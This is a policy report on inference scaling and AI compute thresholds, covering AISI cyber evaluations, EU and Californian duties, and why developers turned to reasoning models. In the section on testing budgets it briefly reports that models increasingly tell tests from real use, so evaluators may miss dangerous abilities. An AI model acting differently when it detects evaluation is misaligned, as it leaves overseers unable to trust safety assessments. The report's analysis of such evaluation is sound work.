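The standard early estimate comes from Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson, published in 2023, before reasoning models existed. Their rule of thumb, which Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* repeats, is that each technique for trading training compute against inference compute can cut either one about tenfold while raising the other somewhat more than tenfold. Combining techniques might save a factor of 100 to 1,000. Where a computer can easily check answers, such as by running automatic tests on a program, they thought a developer could usefully increase inference compute a millionfold and cut training compute a thousandfold.

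*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports a similar rate for newer models. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million inference tokens, while models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The article gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25-fold, but the two counts differ by a factor of only 14. The difference in compute is smaller still, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. A model with a third as many parameters would use less than five times as much compute to process 14 times as many tokens. The comparison also pools models from different developers and dates, so better methods may explain part of the gap.

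Inference compute can substitute for training compute only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude according to Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many*. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores flatten beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period, although that number has generally risen. Models with more training compute also score higher at any inference budget. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was trained with nine times as much compute as gpt-oss-20b and gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a scientific programming test. On an easier customer-service test, the smaller model gained more. A small model can therefore use more inference to catch up on easy tasks, but on hard ones it may fall further behind as both models' inference budgets grow.

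### The same model at ten and a hundred times the budget

Hacking has some of the most detailed measurements. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reported that success rose by about the same number of percentage points each time testers doubled the token limit. AISI's illustration is a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens per attempt and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. Drawing the same trend through those two points gives these figures:

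| Token limit per attempt | Multiple of the first budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 1 | 5% |
| 20 million | 10 | 23% |
| 50 million | 25 | 30% |
| 200 million | 100 | 41%, if returns don't flatten |

Testers who stopped at 2 million tokens would see the model fail nearly every time, but someone who used 20 million would succeed in more than one attempt in five. Even with a 50-million-token limit, AISI's attempts cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60. At a 30% success rate, each success would cost about $33.

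The 2-hour and 14-hour figures come from AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026. The best models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens, and on 14-hour tasks when limited to 50 million. The number of tokens a task needs rises roughly in line with the time it takes a skilled person, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished the 32-step attack on a simulated company network until testers allowed it at least 30 million tokens. Progress also appears faster at the 50-million-token limit, where the trend among leading models over the past year was about 60% steeper than at the lower limit.

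For a developer deciding whether to release a model, a reassuring score at a low testing budget is therefore weak evidence of safety unless scores have already leveled off as the budget grows. But Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so testers could miss a dangerous ability at any budget.

### Where extra computation stops helping

AISI's researchers ran the same kind of test in other fields. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares the compute budgets that published tests usually allow with much larger ones. The gains below are averages across six models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

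| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Larger budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

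The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied widely between models. Scores on the two programming tests rose little, partly because their usual budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the HealthBench result, where scores barely changed with 625 times the usual budget.

Feedback explains some of this. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting a model submit further answers raised its score by 25 points when the testers told it whether each answer was right, and by 9 when they didn't. Few users can give a model this feedback on an open question, but in hacking it comes automatically, because an attack either works or fails.

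Even in hacking, some models gain little from extra tokens. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested two unnamed models and found almost no benefit from raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger token budgets helped agents attack systems but did not meaningfully improve their defensive work, such as finding evidence of an intrusion in security data. If that result holds more widely, attackers will benefit more from cheap inference than defenders will.

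### GovAI's report on inference scaling

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Ord (2025) argues that the consequences of extra inference depend on whether companies use it after release or during training. Using it after release weakens the link between training compute and capability. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold.

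The rate in that example is in line with published estimates. The range is more doubtful, since the plateaus that Ruiloba Portilla describes suggest that such a small model would stop improving well before it had made up a 1,000-fold difference. Ord accepts that gains from today's methods level off, but he expects companies to keep pushing back the point at which this happens. He doesn't want to abandon thresholds, because large models benefit from inference too and the most capable ones will probably still need a lot of training compute.

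Some of the effects he describes would reduce risk. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of a new model, so its effects arrive more slowly. Stolen or published weights are also less useful to anyone who wants to run the model at scale. But a person who needs only a few answers, for instance about biological weapons, can still run the extra inference, which makes more models good enough to provide them.

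Using inference during training could make the gains permanent. A developer would let a model reason at length, train a new model to give the same answers without the reasoning, and repeat the process. AlphaGo Zero improved at Go this way. Its final version was rated 5,185 when it searched ahead and 3,055, about the level of a human professional, when it didn't. As of October 2025, Ord had not seen any company make the method work for language models. He notes that EU oversight would begin only when a company put the resulting model on the EU market.

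### Who can afford it, and who would notice

The main argument against worrying about inference is its cost, but cost is a much weaker barrier for someone with one valuable task, and it falls quickly. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, one with 10,000 times as much inference costs $100. No company could offer such answers to millions of people for every question. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a given level of capability drops five- to tenfold a year. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025. That December it took 5 million and cost roughly a third as much. If prices fell tenfold a year, the $100 answer would cost $1 after two years.

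Heavy use of a model also leaves records with cloud companies, as large training runs do. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari lists 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and finds that the technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use. That assessment assumes a cooperative provider and a user with low to medium skills. None of the 20 would be adequate against a capable state running its own models.

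Cloud companies would also find misuse harder to spot than a large training run. Inference requests are small and numerous, and software often sends them automatically. A hacking run at $10 an attempt would hardly stand out by volume from an ordinary day's programming. Checking the content of requests would reveal more but would reduce users' privacy. Ord adds that inference can run across many sites, which makes it harder to trace by checking customers or monitoring large data centres. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware leaves no record with a cloud provider.

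### Duties to assess a model again

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, covers the widest range of changes. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories run light evaluations at trigger points they define, which can include increases in inference compute or new "affordances", such as access to tools. They carry out a full assessment before release and must repeat it if they have reason to believe their case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Measure 7.6 gives further post-training, additional tools and more inference compute as examples of changes that could undermine that case. Companies record the results in a Model Report, which they submit before release and update as risks evolve, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

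California's SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, and large developers must include a summary of their risk assessments. The law doesn't define the phrase, but large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts. Retraining can clearly qualify, but a higher reasoning limit or a new tool leaves the model itself unchanged, so a developer could argue that neither change requires a new report.

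Some company frameworks have gone further. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, as well as minor updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements. A time limit can catch a series of gains that would each be too small to trigger a review. But companies write these triggers themselves and can change them.

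| Change to a model above the threshold | EU Code of Practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer trains it further | New assessment if the change undermines the earlier one | New report if the modification is substantial |
| Developer allows longer reasoning or adds tools | New assessment if the change undermines the earlier one | Probably no new report |
| Customer spends more per task or builds a team of agents | Developer's monitoring may detect it | No new report |
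| Outsider fine-tunes open weights | Developer's monitoring may detect it; the outsider has duties only above the one-third test | No new report from the original developer |

These duties apply only to models that the law already covers. If a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP gains as much from inference as it would have from ten times the training compute, neither the Code nor SB 53 requires its developer to assess it again. The European Commission could designate the model for its capabilities, but it would first have to find out about the gain.

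### Inference as a way around the thresholds

For a popular service, using heavy inference to stay below a threshold would soon take more compute than it saved in training. Suppose a company can train either a 600-billion-parameter model using 10^26 FLOP or a 190-billion-parameter model using 10^25 FLOP. The larger model answers a typical question in 2,000 tokens, and the smaller one needs 14.4 times as many, the ratio in Ruiloba Portilla's data. Training the smaller model saves 9 × 10^25 FLOP, but each answer takes about 8.5 × 10^15 FLOP more. The extra inference would cancel out the saving after roughly 11 billion answers, or 11 days at a billion answers a day.

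The trade makes more sense for a company that handles a few valuable tasks, and the fact that the law doesn't cover inference could decide a close case. But companies also have reasons unrelated to the law to plan for heavy inference. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the compute used for repeated attempts to the compute used for training, and finds that the best use of a fixed total is a small model trained on much more text than usual. Demand is also growing. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for compute capacity.

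In AISI's tests, the newest flagship models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained the most from larger budgets. Both companies already have duties under the European and Californian laws, so these gains are hard to explain as an attempt to avoid the thresholds.

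## Did regulation or the market cause the turn to reasoning models and distillation in 2024 and 2025?

Technical progress and commercial pressure explain the turn much better than regulation does. OpenAI was working on reasoning before any compute threshold existed, and it released the model from its largest training run in September 2026, when more thresholds applied than ever before. The rules may still have had a smaller effect, but it would be hard to detect because the leading American developers all faced the same rules.

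### Which rules applied at each step

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 contained the first compute threshold to take effect, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. OpenAI was already working on reasoning by then. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you* traces this work to a team called MathGen, which was teaching models to solve high-school competition mathematics in 2022, and dates the main breakthrough to 2023. OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024 (Metz 2024), and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 seventeen days later. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked Biden's order.

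| Date | What developers did | Thresholds in force | Adopted or under debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | OpenAI's MathGen team worked on mathematical reasoning | None | None |
| September 2024 | OpenAI released o1 | US order, 10^26 | EU AI Act, SB 1047 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1 | US order, until 20 January | EU AI Act |
| February 2025 | xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 | None | EU AI Act |
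| August 2025 | OpenAI released GPT-5 | EU, 10^25 | SB 53, RAISE Act |
| September 2026 | OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra | EU, 10^25; California, 10^26 | New York and Illinois, 10^26 |

Companies plan large training runs long in advance, so a rule can influence them before it takes effect. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, more than a year before its duties for general-purpose AI models began, and California's legislature considered SB 1047 for much of 2024. Either could have affected how much money and staff OpenAI put into reasoning that year, but neither can explain why OpenAI started the work.

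Building o1 did not free OpenAI from any duty either. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposes compute thresholds, noted in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that the first two o1 models would probably have fallen outside SB 1047. But GPT-4 would have too, since training it took about a fifth of the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A company that only wanted to stay clear of SB 1047 could have kept training models with about as much compute as GPT-4.

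### How the researchers describe it

Three members of the o1 team discussed its origins in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*. Brown, whose early research was on poker, knew from games how much a program could gain from extra thinking time. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion, took about 30 seconds over a move, and Brown says it was noticeably worse than the best humans if it had to play at once. ChatGPT answered almost immediately, and he wanted to find out how a language model could use more time. Much of the early research failed, but OpenAI's leaders kept funding it.

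Lightman was more doubtful until a model trained with the new method scored higher on mathematics tests than any of the special-purpose systems he and his colleagues had built. The model had also started to detect its own errors and try another approach, which he had not expected from a system that predicts one token at a time.

The researchers give technical reasons for all of this and don't mention regulation. But they were engineers answering a venture capital firm's questions about their engineering, so the omission is only weak evidence that regulation played no part, and the dates matter more.

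### Compute is a cost

Ball made a more general argument in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* in spring 2024, before o1 came out. He contrasted compute thresholds with Dodd-Frank, the 2010 American banking law, which treats banks differently according to their size. Banks want to grow, but AI developers have to pay for compute and will use less of it if they can get the same results, with or without a law. Ball thought a threshold would add "yet another incentive" to an already strong one.

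He cited a Cohere model that he said outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. He also repeated a rumour that OpenAI had shrunk the versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it offered customers by 80% to 90%. Small companies and universities had even more reason to economise, and Chinese developers also faced American chip export controls.

Ball's argument explains why last year's abilities keep appearing in smaller models. But a company that needs less compute for a given result can use the saved compute to train a better model, so its total compute needn't fall. Leading developers have mostly done this, which is why their training compute kept growing about fivefold a year even as training methods improved. Ball acknowledged that frontier developers aim for massive scale, so his argument alone doesn't explain why OpenAI would train a new flagship model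 with less compute than the previous one.

### The price of running a large model

One reason is that customers pay for a large model's size every time they use it. OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. At those prices, a million requests, each with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output, would have cost a business $225,000 with GPT-4.5 and $17,500 with GPT-4o.

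Few customers could justify that price for a modest improvement. The blogger tmychow points out in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that OpenAI's own launch video showed GPT-4.5 doing worse than o3-mini, a reasoning model that cost a fiftieth as much. About six weeks after releasing GPT-4.5, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model.

Running costs and compute thresholds give developers different incentives. tmychow cites reports that GPT-4 used 280 billion parameters for each token and that OpenAI trained it on 13 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A model a quarter of that size, trained on four times as much text, would take the same training compute but cost roughly a quarter as much to run. It would be no further below a compute threshold, so a developer trying to avoid one would have to reduce training compute.

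The models of 2024 look more like an attempt to save on running costs. Based on prices and speeds, tmychow guesses that GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 were four to eight times smaller than GPT-4, with comparable or better performance. Despite the move to smaller models, 33 models had reached the EU's compute threshold by June 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

The desire to cut running costs also explains most distillation, and developers were using the technique well before any law gave them a reason to. DistilBERT dates from 2019, four years before the first compute threshold.

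### Why GPT-5 took less compute than GPT-4.5

GPT-5 is the clearest case of a leading developer reducing its training compute. tmychow estimates that GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, or about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's speculative figure for GPT-5, released six months later, is 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Either number could be far off, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less. Every previous numbered version of GPT had used more than the one before.

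In Epoch AI's explanation, post-training usually took around 1% as much compute as pre-training until about September 2024. Suppose a company spends $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training. Tripling pre-training would cost another $400 million, compared with another $4 million for tripling post-training. Epoch AI thinks that with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training helped at least as much as tripling pre-training.

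The same methods let a developer cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance, so $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could match the $202 million model. Epoch AI based the tenfold figure on limited data, and the figure varies between benchmarks. Even if the true reduction was only threefold, post-training saved far more money than it cost.

OpenAI could have applied these methods to GPT-4.5 itself. But post-training a larger model takes more time and compute, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more high-quality training tasks than it had. It was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models had been consistently better at programming and some people had expected a model called GPT-5 as early as November 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result. Lower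 running costs may also have been a reason, though OpenAI could have cut those by distilling a larger model.

OpenAI has not confirmed this outside reconstruction, but a regulatory explanation fits the same facts badly. If the compute estimates are roughly right, both models were well above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so the reduction didn't free GPT-5 from any European duties. It did take OpenAI back below 10^26 FLOP, but no American threshold was in force in August 2025, when California and New York were still debating theirs.

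OpenAI's overall compute use also did not fall, even though its final training run shrank. Epoch AI estimates, based on press reports of the company's projections, that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute, including experiments, rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The experiments made the new methods usable, and OpenAI would have needed them even without any law.

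### Chips, text and returns

Developers who wanted a much larger training run in 2025 would have had trouble finding the chips. GPT-5 would have taken about 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept up the usual hundredfold increase between generations. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, who estimated that such a run needs at least 200,000 advanced chips and that OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of the year. The company would probably have had to use about half of them for three months. It also needed those chips to run experiments and to serve customers, which by one estimate took 44% of its compute.

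Lockwood reports that Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company had to train GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one had enough compute. That makes a run harder to manage, because distant groups of chips have to keep exchanging updates to the same model.

There is little evidence that a shortage of text caused the turn, though this is a popular explanation. Transformer reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model in 2025, so more text was available. Epoch AI mentions a lack of high-quality data only as something that might slow later growth. Good text may well have been running short, which would have made extra pre-training less useful but not impossible.

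A comparison by tmychow suggests that the returns to pre-training had not declined, although many people concluded from GPT-4.5 that larger runs were no longer worthwhile. The comparison used eight Llama 3 models, with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, that Meta had released within eight months. Meta's methods changed little over that period, so differences between the models mostly show the effect of extra pre-training compute. GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the pattern across these models predicted. The comparison relies on another company's models and on a guess at GPT-4.5's compute.

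The alternatives to scaling up pre-training had improved by the time GPT-4.5 arrived. Smaller models had been getting better for two years, and You believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at programming than Claude Sonnet 3.6, a result he calls "a big disaster" from the company's point of view. A tenfold increase in pre-training could produce all the gains predicted by the scaling laws and still be a worse use of money than reinforcement learning (RL).

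### What a regulatory cause would predict

One pattern does look like avoidance of regulation. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. A model that kept up with the trend of fivefold growth per year would have used about 56 times GPT-4's compute. Three times GPT-4's compute is roughly 6 × 10^25 FLOP, so many leading models stayed below the executive order's threshold of 10^26.

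But two companies appear to have crossed that threshold while the order was in force. Grok 3 was the first model that Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimated at more than 10^26 FLOP, and GPT-4.5 followed ten days later. Both came out within six weeks after the order was revoked. GPT-4's training had taken about three months, so xAI and OpenAI probably did most of the work on these larger models before President Trump took office. They may have expected him to revoke the order, but they could not have known he would when they began planning.

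If compute thresholds caused the turn, developers who did not face them should have turned later or less sharply. China had no compute threshold, yet DeepSeek released R1 only four months after OpenAI released o1. This is only weak evidence against thresholds as the cause, because DeepSeek was following OpenAI and might have built a reasoning model whatever had led OpenAI to build the first one. Chip export controls also gave DeepSeek a reason to save compute.

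*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of the research and development compute budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. Compute rules might lower this share if companies moved spending out of final runs to keep their counted compute low, but these figures offer no real support for such an effect. OpenAI's share is the lowest, but Z.ai's is close to it, and MiniMax's would be about 12% without its video models. OpenAI also had to explore ideas that the Chinese companies could copy, which could also explain its lower share. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error.

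In the summer of 2025, xAI and OpenAI moved in different directions on training compute, though they faced the same rules. If regulation had been driving the change, they should have moved in the same direction. xAI released Grok 4 in July, after a training run that Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest then known. A month later OpenAI released GPT-5, which used less training compute than its predecessor. Neither company faced an American compute threshold, and both had the same notice of the EU's duties. They did differ in resources. According to Transformer, xAI's Colossus was thought to be the only single data centre large enough for a run of 10^27 FLOP.

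Developers' public statements don't support the regulatory explanation either. Cohere warned in 2024 about what companies might do, and Ball described an incentive, but neither named a developer that had changed its research because of a threshold. A company might keep quiet about avoiding a safety law, but opponents of SB 1047 would have benefited from a real example. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a defence of thresholds published soon after the veto, described the leading companies as "doubling down" on larger training runs.

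Large runs returned after the rules had multiplied, contrary to the last prediction, that they would return once the rules lapsed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, when the EU's and California's thresholds both applied and two more states had passed laws. OpenAI said Astra came from its largest training run yet, which used more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). It attributed the model's abilities to large-scale pre-training combined with reinforcement learning (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*).

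Epoch AI had predicted this a year earlier on economic grounds. Post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon cost as much as pre-training and stop being a cheap substitute. New data centres would also relieve the chip shortage. OpenAI may have had technical problems to overcome as well. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis told its clients that OpenAI had solved its pre-training problems and was working on a much larger model, code-named Doug, according to *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* on the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻.

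### The missing comparison

The timing rules out regulation as the origin of reasoning models, and the return to large training runs makes regulation unlikely to be the main cause of the pause in them. Thresholds could still have added a little to the other causes. Ball's argument shows why this is hard to tell, since a regulatory threshold and the cost of compute both give developers a reason to use less compute. OpenAI might have moved some researchers from pre-training to reasoning a few months sooner because SB 1047 was pending, and no public evidence would reveal it.

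To measure the effect of the rules, researchers would need a group of similar developers who weren't subject to them. The executive order covered all the leading American companies at once, and developers that sell in Europe face the AI Act wherever they are based. Chinese companies had no domestic compute threshold, but they also had fewer chips, so regulation wasn't the only difference between them and American companies.

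The nearest substitute for a baseline without regulation is a forecast that leaves regulation out. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP from trends in investment, chip performance, training run length and the number of models released each year. Its central estimate was about 30 by the start of 2027, with a pessimistic estimate of 10 and an optimistic one of 80. If a law deterred half of the developers who would otherwise have crossed the threshold, the count would be about 15, still within that range. The trends behind the forecast also include the 15 months when the executive order was in force, so any effect it had is already in the baseline.

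Regulation may have a larger effect on companies about which there is little public evidence. If a smaller developer trimmed a planned model to stay just under the EU's threshold, few people outside the company would have noticed. The executive order also required little beyond notices and test results, so companies' willingness to cross its threshold is weak evidence of how they would respond to more expensive duties.

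## Are today's duties heavy enough to change what developers research?

Today's duties are too light to change what the companies that train the largest models research. Complying is a much smaller burden for them than losing the capability they would give up by training smaller models. The duties could influence a company whose next model would be just above a threshold, especially a small company selling in Europe. Congress and California are now considering heavier rules, including approval before release, which could give larger companies a reason to stay below a threshold too.

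### What covered developers have to do

In the United States, the duties are mostly to write safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. In California, a large developer has to review its safety framework every year, update it within 30 days of a material change and give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be badly hurt. Illinois will also require a yearly audit from 2028.

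The EU's evaluations take more technical work. Some of the required work isn't new to the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks before any American law required one, so for them the laws mainly make a voluntary practice mandatory.

For a large developer, the maximum fine is much higher in the EU than in California or New York. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine somewhat more for repeat violations. The EU can fine up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which would be €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion.

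A developer pays a fine only if it breaks the rules and somebody notices. The advocacy group ARI, which wants stricter rules, complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance with SB 53 and must rely on whistleblowers, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions. It quotes Governor Newsom as saying that the law "does a little, not enough". The free-market Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises the law for being light, but warns that large developers may file quarterly risk summaries as a formality. The two groups' agreement that the law is light is more convincing because they want opposite things from it.

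### The duties' cost beside the cost of training

Figures for the cost of compliance are scarce. The National Law Review's guide lists the tasks but not their costs, and press reports of the best-known complaint about the cost, from the investor David Sacks, give no figure. A rough estimate is $5 million, assuming a newly covered company hires ten people at $400,000 each and pays $1 million for outside testing.

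Training costs are easier to estimate. An H100 chip running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations a second needs about 6.9 million hours to perform 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $14 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost $140 million, and one of 10^27 FLOP $1.4 billion.

The $5 million would add more than a third to the cost of a run at the EU's threshold, 3.6% at the American states' threshold, and less than 0.4% at 10^27 FLOP. These shares overstate the burden, because the final run is a small part of what a developer spends. At the three companies Denain and Wu studied, final runs used 10% to 23% of research and development compute.

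The same $5 million is 1% of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which the heavier state duties begin. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $9 billion on research and development compute in 2025, about 1,800 times that $5 million.

### When staying below a threshold pays

A developer has reason to train below a threshold only if the duties would burden it more than the loss of capability would. How much capability it would lose depends mostly on how far above the threshold it had planned to train.

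A simple model shows how quickly the loss grows. Suppose that a model's commercial value rises with the logarithm of its training compute, as capability does in Ho and colleagues' equation, and that the company has chosen the most profitable size. Let T be the cost of the planned training run, and r the planned compute divided by the threshold. Then:

profit lost by stopping at the threshold = T × (ln r − 1 + 1/r)

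The company loses T × ln r in value and saves T × (1 − 1/r) in training costs. The net loss from a small cut is very small, because the last operations in the planned run would have added barely more value than they cost.

| Threshold | Planned compute | Planned training cost | Profit lost by stopping at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 (EU) | 1.2 × 10^25 | $17 million | $0.3 million |
| 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | $28 million | $5 million |
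| 10^25 | 10^26 | $140 million | $200 million |
| 10^26 (American states) | 1.2 × 10^26 | $170 million | $3 million |
| 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | $280 million | $54 million |
| 10^26 | 10^27 | $1.4 billion | $2 billion |

If the duties cost $5 million, a newcomer planning a model of up to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP would gain by stopping at the EU's threshold. For the states' threshold, the limit would be about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP. A company planning a model above these limits would do better to train it and comply.

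The range is much narrower for a company that already has a covered model. It has written its framework and hired its compliance staff, so keeping a second model below the threshold saves only the extra cost of one more covered model. If testing and a report would cost $500,000, the company would stop at the states' threshold only if it had planned to exceed that threshold by less than 9%. A newcomer saves the whole cost of compliance, but only if every model it trains stays below the threshold.

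The model leaves out competition, which matters most to the leading companies. If customers mostly want the best AI system available, a developer that falls slightly behind could lose far more than the table shows. On the other hand, a smaller system costs less to run.

Even within these ranges, the response is likely to be modest. A company 20% above a threshold can get below it by training on less text and keep the rest of its research plan. Duties of this size could therefore cause companies to bunch just below the thresholds, but they give companies little reason to move staff from pre-training to other research.

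### Who has the most to gain

Small companies near the EU's threshold have the strongest financial reason to stay below it. A fixed cost takes a larger share of their budget, and the EU's maximum fine for a small company, €15 million, is about the cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run. In California, SB 53's fines and framework duty apply only to large developers. Few companies that can afford a $140 million training run are small anyway.

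The EU's AI Act gives open-weight developers another reason to keep their models out of the systemic-risk category. It exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, but a model loses that exemption if it poses systemic risk.

Other companies may care more about liability or disclosure than about staff costs. *SB 53* lets the state fine large developers for breaking the commitments in their published frameworks, which rivals and people suing the company can also read. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, which makes that part of the disclosure less risky. It is hard to put a dollar figure on these worries, and a cautious company might give up more capability to avoid them than the $5 million example suggests.

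### David Sacks's argument about start-ups

Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, argues that a low threshold would protect large companies from small ones. In an October 2026 post, he attacked a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would classify models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He predicted that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (excerpted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

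Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation. Leading models now take about 10^27 FLOP to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks said the rules would therefore reach developers of much less capable systems, and that rich companies could absorb the costs more easily.

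He is right on the second point arithmetically, because the same $5 million is a hundred times larger relative to the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run than to that of a 10^27 FLOP run. The word "eventually" is also reasonable. If chips keep delivering 1.4 times as much compute per dollar each year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, a run that costs $14 million today will cost $2.6 million in five years, which many start-ups could afford.

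But most start-ups don't train large models from scratch, and a revenue test could exempt those that do. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The state laws have no revenue minimum for their basic duties. Sacks also has an interest in the outcome because he invests in the kind of company he wants to exempt.

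TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson saying the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". This general defence doesn't address the point about fixed costs. The draft's threshold for blocking a model partly does, because few start-ups' models would come close to it. The government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

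Safety advocates disliked that limit for the opposite reason. They said the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

### What approval before release would change

Three federal bills on frontier AI would go well beyond publishing and reporting requirements. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The table gives their status in early December 2026.

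| Bill | Main addition to today's duties | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Government approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy) | Binding safety standards, government testers inside companies, liability, possible limits on growth in capabilities | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised; Republican co-leader of the original not formally on the new version |

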